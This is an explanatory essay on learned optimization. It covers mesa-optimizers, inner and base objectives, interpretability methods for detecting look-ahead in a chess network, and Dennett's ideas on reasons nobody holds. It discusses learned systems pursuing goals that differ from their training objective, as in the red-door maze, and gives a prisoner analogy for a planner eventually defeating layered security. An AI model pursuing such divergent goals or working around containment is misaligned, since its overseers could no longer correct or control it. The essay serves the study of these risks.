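# Optimized systems, learned optimizers and where foresight lies

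## Optimizers, optimized systems and foresight

Neural networks that play games or write text often act as if they were looking ahead. This may work entirely because of how training shaped the network, or the network may itself represent what could happen later and choose accordingly. Chess is a case small enough to follow move by move.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) uses a chess puzzle as its running example. White moves a knight to g6, and Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn. White's rook then moves to h4 and gives checkmate, two moves after the sacrifice if each player's turn counts as one move. Jenner and colleagues gave the puzzle to the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine, and left out the separate search program that the full engine uses to try out continuations. The network finds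 the knight move on its own, taking in the board position and giving a probability for every legal move in a single pass.

The knight move is good because of the mate, but the network may not represent the mate at all. Perhaps training on a great many positions taught it to rate the knight move highly when the pieces stand roughly like this, in which case nothing inside it would need to represent a rook on h4. Or perhaps the network does represent the rook's arrival on h4, and rates the knight move highly for that reason. The move would be the same either way. The network's training data came from tree searches that an earlier model had run, so something looked ahead before this network existed, but that doesn't settle whether the network itself looks ahead.

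### How training works

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. The version of Leela's network in the chess study has 109 million. Training sets them by a loop, which *PRAISE* (2026), a guide for scientists who don't program, lays out batch by batch. The parameters begin at initial values, often random ones. The training program feeds in a batch of examples and collects the network's outputs. A loss function compares the outputs with the targets for those examples and turns the discrepancy into a number, larger for worse errors. The program then calculates the gradient, which gives for each parameter the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter alone changed slightly. It shifts all the parameters a small step the other way:

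θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for the parameters, L for the average loss on the batch and η for the size of the step. The loop then repeats with the updated parameters and the next batch. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that each batch is usually a small random sample of the data.

Each update depends on the current parameters and on errors over examples the network has already processed. No term in the formula refers to the next batch or to the positions the finished network will face. The targets may contain information about what came later within an example. Leela's did, since a search had played positions forward to produce them, but that search was over before its result entered an update. If the trained network does well on a new position, that position must share something with the old ones that the parameters capture. They could share a pattern of pieces,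 or the same method of calculation could work on all of them. The second possibility is how a process that only corrects past errors might produce a network that looks ahead.

After training, the parameters normally stay fixed while people use the network. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026) call this "train then deploy" in *In-Place Test-Time Training* and want to move away from it. Their method lets a language model keep adjusting some of its parameters during use. Such work is growing quickly. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) counts 87 papers on it, and *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes one method that learns from the model's own sampled answers. These methods, too, compute their updates from text that has already arrived or answers the model has already given. When the parameters are fixed, a network could represent the future of the position in front of it only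 in its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes afresh for each input.

### Optimizers and the things they produce

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) is the source of the standard vocabulary for the difference between shaping and choosing. Under its definition, a system is an optimizer if it internally searches a space of possibilities (such as outputs, plans or policies) for those that score high on an objective function that the system explicitly represents. Gradient descent qualifies, since it moves through possible parameter settings and uses the loss to improve them. So does a planning program that goes through possible plans and keeps the best. Whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, not on how well things turn out under its influence.

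A system can be optimized without being an optimizer. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it runs no algorithm. Its designer searched through possible lids to find one that held. An image classifier is a less obvious example because it does compute something. Training searched for parameters that give low error, but the finished classifier generally doesn't search when it labels a picture.

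The bottle cap example comes from Filan's *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, which credits Abram Demski with thinking of it. Filan was arguing against an alternative definition, on which a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were missing or did something random. By that definition the cap is an optimizer, and Filan's liver is an optimizer of his bank balance, since he would not be alive to earn anything without a working liver. That seems plainly wrong. One reader replied that a genuine optimizer would keep the water in under a much wider range of conditions, including hostile ones, than an ordinary cap can. This test is better, but it still looks only at behaviour, and a large enough stock of prepared responses might pass it.

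Filan wanted a definition that one could check against a system's workings without running it. When he later looked back on the post, he still knew of none, and Hubinger and colleagues concede that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition. The bottle cap and the planning program are easy to classify anyway, but trained networks are harder because nobody wrote their internal workings, and it can be difficult to tell even what would count as a candidate option or a score.

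If training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, there are two optimizers. The base optimizer is the training process, usually gradient descent. The learned optimizer, or mesa-optimizer (*mesa* is meant as the opposite of *meta*), is the trained network, which does its own searching. The term refers to the whole network and doesn't imply that there is a separate agent inside it.

Each has its own objective, and a maze example from the same paper shows how they can differ. Suppose training rewards an agent for reaching doors, and every door in training happens to be red. The base objective is reaching doors, the criterion by which training selects among possible networks. If the agent finds its routes by search, the mesa-objective is the criterion that search uses. This might be reaching doors or reaching red things, since both earn full reward in training. The behavioural objective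 is what the agent's behaviour appears to optimize. Formally, it is the objective recovered by perfect inverse reinforcement learning, a technique that infers a reward function from behaviour. If the agent is later placed among blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, and its mesa-objective is reaching red things, it will head for the red objects, because the network's actions no longer depend on the base objective once training ends.

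A bottle cap also has a behavioural objective, in the trivial sense that it behaves perfectly like a bottle cap, but it has no mesa-objective.

Optimization can therefore happen at two levels. The base optimizer can do it in advance and produce an amortized policy, which maps situations to actions without further search. Alternatively, the learned network can optimize its action for each situation as it arises. Hubinger and colleagues thought it plausible that a plain reinforcement-learning network would have to learn something like a tree search to play chess well. This hypothesis is worth checking in Leela's policy network, which rates above 2600 on the chess site Lichess without any external search.

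### Rationale, look-ahead and foresight

None of these terms refers to reasons or the future. A rationale is the reason a behaviour is good, whether or not anything represents that reason. For example, a chess network might favour knight forks, in which one knight attacks two pieces at once, and recognize them purely by their geometry. Jenner and colleagues think a network might learn this kind of shortcut. The rationale for favouring forks is that the opponent can often save only one of the two pieces, but nothing in the network needs to encode the capture that follows. The philosopher Daniel Dennett uses the term "free-floating rationale" for a reason that nobody represents.

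Look-ahead is information inside a network about later steps, whether or not the network uses it. Jenner and colleagues use the word more narrowly, to mean reasoning about future moves. If some activations in the knight puzzle encoded the rook's move to h4 but no later computation used them, the network would contain look-ahead that didn't affect its choice of move. Even a preference that forms inside a network can fail to reach its output. In one position from *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a chess network's middle layers favour a winning rook sacrifice, but the final layer ranks it third.

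Foresight is representing a possible future and using that representation to guide present action. In the knight puzzle, the network would have to represent the rook on h4 and prefer the knight move because of that representation. Disturbing the representation would then tend to disturb the preference. Representing a single future is enough, and that future need not come about. A player who gives up a knight expecting mate has used foresight even if they missed a defence.

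### What probes, patching and ablation can show

The move on the board is the same in all these cases, so telling the cases apart requires looking at the network's activations. Researchers can do this with a probe, a small model trained to read a given piece of information from the activations. The simplest kind computes a prediction ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is a list of activations and g puts the result into the right form, such as a set of probabilities. Training on labelled examples sets W and b and leaves the studied network unchanged. If the probe predicts well on new examples, the information can be read from the activations.

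A probe can establish little more than that by itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) warns that a probe may have detected something merely correlated with its target, that the network may never use the information, and that a flexible enough probe can do well by exploiting noise. Chess adds another difficulty. The best continuation follows from the present position, so a network that simply keeps a full record of the board already holds everything needed to work out the rook move, and a powerful probe could do the working out. Researchers guard against this by keeping probes simple and running controls. A simple probe on Leela's network identified the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy, while probes of the same design managed 15% on a copy with random parameters. Training evidently made the information easy to extract, but the comparison doesn't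 show whether the network uses it.

To find out, researchers have to intervene in the network's computation. In activation patching, they replace some of a network's activations with activations from another run and watch how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrites the activations at one chosen place with the saved ones, and lets the rest of the computation proceed as usual. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", the activations at that place carry information about the landmark, and the model uses it. Repeating the procedure at other places shows where in the network this happens. The choice of prompts determines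 what the procedure finds. If an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt replaced the Louvre one, the same procedure would locate where the model represents the language.

Ablation deletes activations, usually by setting them to zero or to their average value. It is blunter than patching because zeroing removes everything those activations encode and tends to push a network further from the states it normally enters.

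The direction of a patch also matters. Copying activations from an altered run into a normal one tests whether the original activations were necessary for the behaviour, while copying from a normal run into an altered one tests whether they are enough to restore it. If the behaviour needs two components, restoring only one has no effect even though both matter, and if either component is enough, knocking out one has no effect. A null result from patching or ablation is therefore weaker evidence than a positive one, and *PatchLens* (2026), which explains the technique to non-experts, is too quick to treat an unchanged output as a sign that the information is elsewhere. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup components made up for about 70% of what the disabled component had contributed.

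To test for foresight, researchers could take two positions that differ in something that matters only later, such as whether the rook can give mate on h4, and swap only the activations that seem to encode the later event. If the swap weakens the preference for the knight move, the choice depended on those activations. Jenner and colleagues ran similar interventions and report that Leela's choice does depend on information about the later move, but they did not test whether the network compares several lines of play.

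### Two ways of sorting systems

"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) distinguishes systems that were only optimized from systems that perform optimization themselves. The chess puzzle suggests a second distinction, between systems whose reasons for a choice lie only in their training and systems that represent those reasons themselves. The two distinctions agree on easy cases. A bottle cap runs no search and represents no reasons. A program that predicts where each of several plans would lead and picks the best one both searches and represents the future outcome that makes its choice a good one.

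The distinction between optimized systems and optimizers may not sort systems the same way as the distinction between a reason that lies in training and a reason the system holds. A network that represented a single line of play (knight, pawn, rook) and moved on the strength of it would seem to hold the reason for its move, but it would hardly count as an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, because it would have no alternatives to compare. Conversely, a network might search through candidate labels for a picture, score each against an objective and return the best, without representing any future. If the two distinctions do differ, which should decide whether a network's foresight is its own?

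## The view that internal search marks a system's own foresight

On one view, a network's foresight is its own if it searches among options by a criterion it represents. Otherwise, whatever looks like foresight in its behaviour belongs to the training that shaped it. This view draws on a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, which opens by separating a system's "purpose", what some optimizer shaped it to do, from its "goal", what the system itself optimizes for. Every AI system has a purpose, but whether it also has a goal depends on what goes on inside it.

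In one of their examples, pressing a button turns a lamp on ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. Training rewards an agent for having the lamp on. An agent that searches for the actions that produce the most light will press the button as often as it can, and so will one that searches for the actions that produce the most button presses. One could add an agent that runs no search and just has a strong tendency to press any button in view. All of these agents have the same purpose, and nobody watching them during training could tell them apart. But only the light-maximizer presses the button because the lamp will come on. The press-maximizer pursues pressing for its own sake, and the agent with the bare tendency has no goal in Hubinger and colleagues' sense.

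Hubinger and colleagues write about purposes and goals, and worry that a system might competently pursue a goal nobody intended. They don't take the further step from goals to foresight, which goes roughly as follows. When someone acts for the sake of a later result, their reason combines a prediction that the act will lead to the result with a standard by which the result is good. If a system predicts where its options lead, scores the predicted outcomes by its own criterion and takes the best option, it contains both the prediction and the standard. Its choice comes from them, so the system holds the reason for its choice.

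In the knight puzzle, a network of this kind would consider the sacrifice and other moves, predict the rook's mate on h4, and score that outcome above the others. The explanation "because it leads to mate" would then describe a stage in the network's computation as well as a fact about chess.

### What a system gains by searching

As in the maze with the red doors, the base objective stops affecting what the network does once training ends. Hubinger and colleagues write training and choice as two separate maximizations, on the assumption that the network finds the best policy for its own objective:

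θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)]

π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here argmax means "the value that makes the following quantity largest", and E is the expected value. The upper line describes training, which searches for parameters θ whose policy π_θ, the network's way of acting, does best on the base objective O_base. The lower line describes how the network arrives at that policy using its mesa-objective O_mesa. Training evaluates only the policy, so O_mesa can be anything that yields good behaviour on the training data. After training, only the optimization in the lower line continues.

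Any network with fixed parameters no longer depends on its base objective, even an image classifier that does no search, so this independence does not set searching networks apart. But a network that searches still uses a criterion to choose, so an explanation of its choice can cite something the network is doing now.

Search can also handle situations that training never included. A searching network only has to find a good action for its current situation, whereas training has to build heuristics that will work in whatever situation arises, and can correct them only after something has gone wrong. When Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues posted this part of the paper to a forum as *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, one reader claimed that heuristics alone could reach any level of performance. Another replied with an extreme example, a game in which players take turns adding an A or a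 B to a string. After each turn, the string is replaced by its SHA-256 hash, a scrambled version that nobody knows how to predict except by computing it. After ten turns, the first player wins if the first binary digit is a 1.

In a one-player version with a random starting string, guessing wins about half the time, and patterns from earlier games don't help. To do reliably better, a player has to compute where different sequences of letters lead. The first reader conceded this case and limited the claim to "realistic" tasks, but couldn't yet define "realistic". The reader also noted that a big enough network could memorize the output for every input. The game shows that search can be indispensable, but it doesn't show how often, because most tasks have far more regularity than a hash function.

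### Plants, humans and evolution

The best-known comparison is with evolution, which selects organisms roughly for inclusive genetic fitness, the number of copies of its genes that an organism passes on directly or through relatives. On Hubinger and colleagues' account, plants run heuristics that evolution selected in advance and aren't trying to achieve anything. Human brains also contain goal-directed optimization algorithms, so humans do things that are entirely new in evolutionary terms, such as building computers, and things that score very badly by evolution's criterion. Someone who decides not to have children is weighing possible lives by standards that evolution helped to produce but that don't include the spread of their genes.

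On the search view, the person has a reason for the decision because they compared possible futures. A plant's behaviour may suit later conditions, but the plant was merely shaped to behave that way and compared no futures. Because the person's decision goes against evolution's criterion, it is hard to credit evolution with the foresight.

Hubinger and colleagues offer the analogy as an evocative illustration and, to some extent, an existence proof, but don't expect it to survive intense scrutiny. It remains the standard analogy. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) also uses it, giving pleasure, love and curiosity as the human objectives, and adds that a mesa-optimizer could arise whenever gradient descent trains a flexible model, even one that only learns to predict the next word.

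Humans don't obviously fit the definition, though. Filan raised this in a 2021 interview with Hubinger on AXRP, Filan's AI safety podcast. He said that he jumps at loud noises, was asking questions because the interview was on his calendar, and cooks when he is hungry. None of this looks like a search through possible futures for the one that scores best. Hubinger replied that comparing every possibility before every movement would take far too much computation. A person can rely mostly on heuristics and occasionally use careful planning to change them. He counts humans as real mesa-optimizers, but not as a central example.

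*Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, a forum post, goes further and argues that humans clearly fail the definition. It argues that a brain usually considers three or four alternatives at most, so most of the selection happens in the heuristics that produce them. It also questions whether the brain compares those few alternatives against an explicit objective.

A commenter answered with an example of three prisoners. Alice thinks about escape in every free moment. Carol reads and socializes, and would walk out only if she found a door open. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the remaining hour watching the guards and planning a breakout. A prison with five layers of security, each 90% reliable, will hold Carol with 99.999% certainty, but Bob will eventually arrange for all five to fail at once. This seems right, and it suggests that the search view should apply to particular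 choices rather than to whole systems, since Bob's escape would show his own foresight even if the rest of his day didn't.

The childlessness example shows that a system's goals can differ from the criterion that produced the system, but that might also be true of systems that don't search. Vladimir Mikulik, one of the 2019 paper's authors, distinguished "optimised" from "optimising" in an informal restatement, *Utility ≠ Reward*. In the later forum discussion, he said he would happily drop the claim that agents are well described as optimizers, but wanted to keep the claim that their goals, however they are described, generally differ from the reward. If he is right that the second claim can be true without the first, a gap between a system's goal and its training criterion is evidence that the goal is the system's own, but not evidence of search.

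### Why the definition looks inside

On AXRP, Hubinger defended defining an optimizer by its mechanism, although a definition based on behaviour would be much easier to apply because people can observe behaviour. He wants to know how likely training is to produce an optimizer and what that optimizer would do in a new environment. A network that searches for actions that serve an objective might behave the same throughout training as one that runs a large collection of heuristics. The two could still behave very differently in a new environment, and their behaviour during training wouldn't show which kind of network training had produced.

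Whether training produces an optimizer or another system that fits the data equally well depends on the training method's inductive biases, its tendencies to reach some solutions rather than others. A common suggestion is that training favours simple solutions. Whether this makes optimizers more or less likely depends on how simple they are, and judging that requires some idea of their internal structure. Filan objected that gradient descent selects mainly on behaviour, and that researchers can say little about the internals of networks. Hubinger agreed with both points and thought they made the problem worse. If two networks behave identically on the training data, watching that behaviour more closely won't distinguish them.

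Hubinger offered OpenAI Five as a likely example of the difference. OpenAI trained this group of networks to play Dota 2, a team video game, at a professional level. From outside, they were plainly trying to win. Hubinger guessed that they had no very coherent objective inside and consisted mostly of heuristics that gradient descent had selected because they led to wins. If so, they were closer to plants than to Bob. He also guessed that most networks of the time lacked the internal structure his definition requires. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) has since presented a network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game, as a real mesa-optimizer.

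Inspecting a program's internals can also mislead readers about its objective. Filan described a badly written maze program in which a variable called "my_utility" holds the length of a path and a function called "my_maximizer" minimizes it. The program finds the shortest path, but someone who read only the names would think it looks for the longest. Hubinger replied that the program's objective is the negative of what the name suggests. The objective is the criterion the computation actually selects by, and identifying it requires understanding how the parts work together.

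This is a good argument for examining mechanisms, which the search view depends on, since two networks can play the same knight move for different reasons. It is a weaker argument for treating search as the mechanism that matters, because networks with identical behaviour might also differ in whether they predict anything, and discovering that would also require looking inside them.

### How training and search divide the work

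To consider when training would produce a network that searches, Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits. Each bit halves the set of possibilities still under consideration, so ten bits pick out about one possibility in a thousand. They hypothesize that reliably good performance in a given environment takes some minimum number of bits, which can come from training or from the network as it runs. Tic-tac-toe needs no search at run time because a few simple rules give perfect play, but more varied tasks may need it.

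Their model divides the work as follows:

x* = argmax_x [(P − f(x))/N + x]

N is the number of different situations, or instances, in the environment, each assumed to need a completely different policy. P is the total optimization power of training, in bits, which should be roughly proportional to the number of training steps. The variable x is the optimization power that the trained network applies by its own search in each instance. Training uses f(x) bits to build a network that can do this, which leaves P − f(x) for tuning the network's behaviour directly. That remainder is divided among all N instances, so each gets (P − f(x))/N. The network can apply all of its search to the current instance, so x isn't divided by N. The best value, x*, maximizes the total optimization each instance gets. P − f(x) must be at least zero because training can't use more than P bits.

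The paper doesn't specify f. As an illustration, let P = 1000 and f(x) = x², so that each extra bit of search ability takes more optimization to build than the last. Setting the derivative of the total to zero gives 1 − 2x/N = 0, or x = N/2, provided that x² is at most 1000.

| Instances (N) | Search per instance (x*) | Bits spent building the search | Tuning per instance from training | Total per instance | Total without any search |
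|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 25 | 97.5 | 102.5 | 100 |
| 40 | 20 | 400 | 15 | 35 | 25 |
| 100 | about 31.6 | 1000 | 0 | about 31.6 | 10 |

With ten instances, search adds only 2.5 bits to the 100 that training could supply alone. With forty, the network's search contributes more than training does. With a hundred, the formula x = N/2 gives 50 bits of search, which would take 2500 bits to build. Training has only 1000, so x stops at the square root of 1000, about 31.6, and nothing remains for tuning. Even so, each instance gets more than three times what it would get without search.

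This gives a reason for the contrast between plants and animals. Evolution has to spread its selection over a huge range of circumstances, so the policies it builds directly into plants must be fairly simple. An animal with a nervous system can do some optimizing on the spot, using information about its actual surroundings. The zero in the table means only that training does no tuning for any particular instance. Training has still used its entire budget to produce a network that can search, so its contribution to what happens next is not zero. The search view therefore depends on distinguishing between producing a system that makes choices and making those choices.

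Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model and say that many of its assumptions are questionable. The result depends heavily on the assumption that every instance needs a distinct policy. If the forty instances fell into ten groups that each needed one policy, N would be 10 and the best amount of search would drop from 20 bits to 5. One reader of the forum version pointed out that GPT-2, an early language model, handled many tasks with a single way of predicting text, so more varied tasks can make shared training more valuable rather than less.

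The model also assumes that how hard it is to build a searcher doesn't depend on the environment. Another reader objected that a good search procedure draws on what is already known about its problem. Finding the longest path through a network of points is hard in general, but easy if the connections all have a direction and never form a loop. The authors replied that the difficulty will vary somewhat, but that environments probably differ more in how much optimization they need than in how hard it is to build an optimizer. Nobody has measured f for a real network, and it isn't clear how to count the bits that gradient descent applies. One commenter suggested asking what fraction of all possible parameter settings would do at least as well, but that fraction is hard to define because the parameters vary continuously and have no natural limits.

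### Why speed favours precomputed heuristics

Search takes time because a network has to generate and evaluate options before it can act. On AXRP, Hubinger compared search with a lookup table that gives the same answers. The table would be faster to use than the search procedure but far larger, because it has to store a response for every situation. If training penalizes run time, it becomes worthwhile to do more of the work beforehand and leave the network with heuristics that it can apply immediately.

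The table's middle row shows the effect of adding a penalty for run time, which the original model doesn't have. Suppose each bit of search lowers the score by half a bit's worth. With forty instances, the best amount of search falls from 20 bits to 10, and training's contribution rises from 15 bits per instance to 22.5. Each instance now gets 32.5 bits of optimization in total rather than 35, but the network responds faster.

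A preference for short descriptions has the opposite effect. Suppose the task is to solve one long, complicated maze. A general method for finding paths takes much less space to describe than a list of every turn, so training that strongly favoured short descriptions might produce a network that can solve any maze, even if it was trained on only one. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect penalties on description length to favour mesa-optimizers and penalties on run time to disfavour them.

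It is still unclear which pressure is stronger in practice. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) argues that ordinary deep learning gives a network a fixed amount of computation and selects only weakly for short descriptions, so training will usually favor methods that need less computation than inner search. The exceptions would be tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomized mazes. If this is right, humans are a poor guide to neural networks. Evolution has to specify a brain through a limited amount of DNA, which favors compact procedures, whereas gradient descent sets each parameter directly. Hubinger and colleagues had already noted this difference.

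Hubinger doubts that the trade-off between training and run-time computation is as simple as the model implies. Filan suggested to him that search becomes likely when a network has a lot of computation at run time relative to training. Hubinger replied that more of either might favour search. With longer training, the process may move past the first solution that fits the data to a simpler one, and he thinks search is simple. He added that developers don't usually train that far past the point of fitting the data, and that the inductive biases of neural networks are poorly understood.

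### From selecting to foreseeing

No quantity in the model refers to the future. Bits measure how narrowly a process selects, whatever the options are. A program that picks the best of about a million captions for a photograph applies 20 bits of optimization without forecasting anything. A driver who predicts where two roads lead and takes the better one applies only one bit, but does use foresight. So the model could correctly predict where search will arise without predicting where foresight will.

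Defenders of the search view can fairly reply that they only ever meant searches that score predicted outcomes, but then much of the foresight depends on the predictions. Demski's *Selection vs Control*, a response to the 2019 paper, observes that a search inside an agent can do only as well as the agent's model of its environment allows. The search picks the option that looks best in the model, but how good that option is depends on the actual environment. A reader of the forum version made a related objection, that search generalizes well only if the system can work out what its options are, what would follow from each and how good those consequences would be. In an unfamiliar maze, considering more routes doesn't help a network that is wrong about where they go.

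Hubinger and colleagues are cautious about a closely related inference. They are ultimately worried about a system that pushes the world in a coherent but unsafe direction. They assume that search gives a system enough structure to have coherent objectives, but say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. Inferring foresight from search is a larger step, because it requires accurate or at least usable predictions as well as a coherent objective.

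Training can also save a network work at run time by giving it a criterion that is a convenient proxy for the base objective, as Hubinger and colleagues describe. Humans care directly about food, company and avoiding pain, which in our ancestors' world went along with surviving and reproducing. Because children dislike pain, they don't have to work out that stubbing a toe might slightly lower their chances of reproducing twenty years later. A child who sees a step coming and lifts its foot has predicted an outcome and judged it by a standard of its own, so on the search view the child holds the reason for lifting its foot. But the child doesn't need to know why pain is worth avoiding in the first place.

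## Dennett's view that reasons can exist without anyone holding them

A cuckoo hatches in another species' nest and soon pushes the other eggs out. There is a good reason for this, since chicks from those eggs would compete with it for its adoptive parents' attention. But the newly hatched cuckoo has never met a competitor. Dennett (1992), in *Verbal Language as a Communicative System*, calls the behaviour's evolutionary rationale perfectly clear but thinks the cuckoo is unaware of it.

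Natural selection explains how the rationale could shape the behaviour anyway. Some ancestral chicks happened to push harder than others at whatever lay beside them. Those that emptied the nest got more food, so more of them survived to pass on the tendency. Each step depended on how chicks had fared. The chicks didn't compare a crowded nest with an empty one in advance, and neither did selection, which is only a name for the fact that some chicks left more descendants than others.

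Dennett calls reasons that exist without anyone holding them "free-floating rationales". In a passage quoted on the blog New Savanna (2015), he says that nobody, including the bird and its ancestors, recognized the rationale of a bird's behaviour. He often writes that evolution "chose" a design or "discovered" a reason, but he puts such verbs in quotation marks to warn readers not to take them literally.

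On the search view, if apparent foresight isn't the network's own, it belongs to the training that shaped the network. Dennett's view also allows that nobody had any foresight. Suppose a chess network learns only from wins and losses and comes to favour knight sacrifices in positions like the one in the puzzle. Training strengthens the habit because the sacrifices tend to lead to wins. But the updates draw only on finished games, and the people who wrote the training program may never have thought about such positions. The rationale explains the habit, although neither the programmers nor the training process represented it.

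Leela's policy network is a less pure case, because the searches that produced its training data looked ahead. Whether there is foresight in training therefore depends on what the training involved, and showing that the network has no foresight doesn't answer that question.

Many explanations depend on reasons that someone holds. Dennett (1974) gives the example of the law of supply and demand, which is easy to understand because people know what they want and how much they want it, and try to buy it as cheaply as they can. But an explanation of intelligence can't keep relying on intelligent agents, or it assumes what it is supposed to explain. Dennett takes Darwin's theory as the model of an explanation that avoids this circularity.

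### Predicting behaviour as if it were reasoned

Some birds that nest near the ground lead predators away from their chicks by fluttering as if they had a broken wing. In *Kinds of Minds* (1996), Dennett writes out the reasoning that would justify the display. The bird can't defend its chicks once a predator finds them. The predator might follow the bird instead if it expected to catch the bird, as it would if the bird seemed unable to fly. Dennett finds it incredible that any bird thinks all this, but he has no doubt that this rationale shaped the behaviour.

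Describing the bird this way means taking what Dennett calls the intentional stance. An observer treats a system as an agent with beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will do whatever would satisfy those desires if the beliefs were true. In *Intentional Systems in Cognitive Ethology*, Dennett (1983) recommends this method to researchers of animal behaviour as an interim way of describing animals. It lets them use the mental terms that behaviourists avoid, without yet committing them to a particular account of how an animal processes information.

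The intentional stance can produce predictions worth testing. If a bird wants to hold a predator's attention, it should intensify its display when the predator looks away. The ethologist Carolyn Ristau found that piping plovers do this. Cows don't eat birds, so trying to lure a cow away would be pointless, and some plovers squawk and peck at cows instead.

None of this explains how a plover manages it. The bird might have an internal model of the predator's mind, but Dennett thinks it more likely has a long list of responses, each linked to a cue: if you see x, do A; if you see y, do B. With a good enough list, a plover could behave very effectively without representing what the predator wants or will do next. Dennett calls this competence without comprehension. The list is much like an amortized policy, since evolution has already matched the responses to the cues.

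Another ethologist, Andrew Whiten, has suggested that such lists eventually become too long to be practical. Suppose that ten cues can each show that a predator is losing interest, and that each should affect ten responses. Linking every cue directly to every response would take 100 links. If all the cues instead fed into one internal state that controlled all the responses, 20 links would be enough. This resembles the argument that varied environments favour learned optimizers, although the internal state needn't search for anything. Dennett sees the appeal of using fewer links but isn't sure that animals need to, because nobody knows how many separate circuits a nervous system can run at once. He suggests that a brain might manage a few hundred thousand.

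Dennett has also applied the idea to trained networks. His 1992 paper compares the cuckoo with connectionist networks, which learn through many small changes to the strengths of their connections. He borrows a distinction from Andy Clark and Annette Karmiloff-Smith between knowledge that is *in* a system and knowledge that is available *to* it. Training can tie knowledge so closely to one task that the system can't use it for anything else.

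Dennett warns against exaggerating how narrow learned skills are. A trained pianist has practised only with the hands, but will probably do better on an organ's pedals than someone with no training. A rat that has learned a maze has learned roughly how to get to the food, rather than a fixed series of leg movements.

In the knight puzzle, the network's representation of the rook on h4 may only be able to raise the score of this one sacrifice. If the representation also helped the network judge other moves, or respond when Black does something unexpected, the network would understand more of why the sacrifice works.

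### Creatures that test their options first

Dennett sorts minds into four kinds, each of which adds something to the one before. Darwinian creatures behave as natural selection has built them to. Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, also change their behaviour during their lives through trial, reward and punishment. *Some different ways to think*, which summarizes the scheme, describes Popperian creatures as able to learn by trying things out in their heads. They are named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who said that this lets our hypotheses die in our place. Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also think with tools they get from their culture, above all words.

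A Popperian creature must have some way to reject bad options before acting on them. Dennett calls this an inner environment, and argues that it has to contain a good deal of information about the outer one, or the creature's choices would be no better than chance. But it doesn't have to be a working replica. Pilots can learn from a flight simulator which moves would be fatal, but they could also learn a lot from a book that described what might go wrong. Either way, information about an action's consequences affects their choice before they act.

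A Popperian creature is similar to a learned optimizer, which also considers options and acts on the one that passes its test. One difference is that the creature's test has to use information about where its options lead, while a program that picks captions for photographs doesn't need that information.

A creature might also be Popperian without being an optimizer in the strict sense. Babies who have just learned to crawl refuse to go out onto a sheet of glass above a visible drop, even if they have never fallen. According to Dennett, the body reacts with fear to the thought of the action, and this reaction carries information from the baby's ancestors' experience. The reaction filters out a dangerous option, but it isn't obvious that the baby represents an objective or scores several options against it.

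The baby may hold one reason while a further one remains free-floating, like the child who lifts its foot without knowing why pain is worth avoiding. Similarly, a chess network that chose the knight move because it represented the mate would hold the reason for that move. It wouldn't also need to represent why looking for mates is useful, or that training had favoured networks that found them. Dennett also says that Popperian creatures in general behave as if they had asked themselves what to think about before asking what to do, though they don't have to ask themselves anything.

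Actual minds don't divide neatly into these kinds. Dennett (2018), in *Comment to Clatterbuck*, calls all four of his creatures caricatures and discusses a rat that falls somewhere between the Skinnerian and the Popperian. If the rat eats a new food and a drug then makes it vomit, it will avoid food with that smell, even though the food was harmless. Because it learns this from one bad experience, the rat gets some of the benefit of an internal model that it can update quickly. But experimenters can easily fool it, because it relies on the smell without understanding what made it ill. Dennett describes this as a simpler substitute for a more comprehending model. A network might similarly give each candidate move a quick good or bad rating without working out what would follow.

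Dennett sees comprehension as a matter of degree, in humans as well as in rats. People often reject an idea because they dislike the feel of it, well before examining it. Children start to use words before they understand them, and adults keep adjusting what they mean by a word, mostly without noticing.

### How much to assume about other minds

Dennett thinks researchers should begin by supposing that an animal lacks human-level comprehension, even when it behaves much as a person would, and give this up only when the evidence requires it. His main reason is that competence without comprehension is so common in nature. He quotes the primatologist Frans de Waal, who holds that if chimpanzees' social behaviour resembles ours, by far the simplest assumption is that the psychological processes behind it are similar too. Dennett rejects this as a starting point, though he agrees that it is the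 simplest assumption and finds it attractive.

Animals that seem clever can also have surprising gaps in their abilities. *Kinds of Minds* retells an ancient story about a dog that was following a scent and reached a three-way fork. It sniffed two of the paths, found nothing, and ran down the third without sniffing it, as if it had reasoned by elimination. But few dogs can work out how to unwind a leash from a lamppost. Dolphins can easily leap out of the water, but they don't leap over a tuna net to escape.

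In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), Dennett applies the same caution to attitudes. People tend to think that being awake and doing things is the whole point of life. In evolutionary terms, a life spent mostly asleep is just as good, and it uses less energy. Dennett thinks someone would have to show that other species enjoy being awake as much as people do, and he doesn't expect that to be easy.

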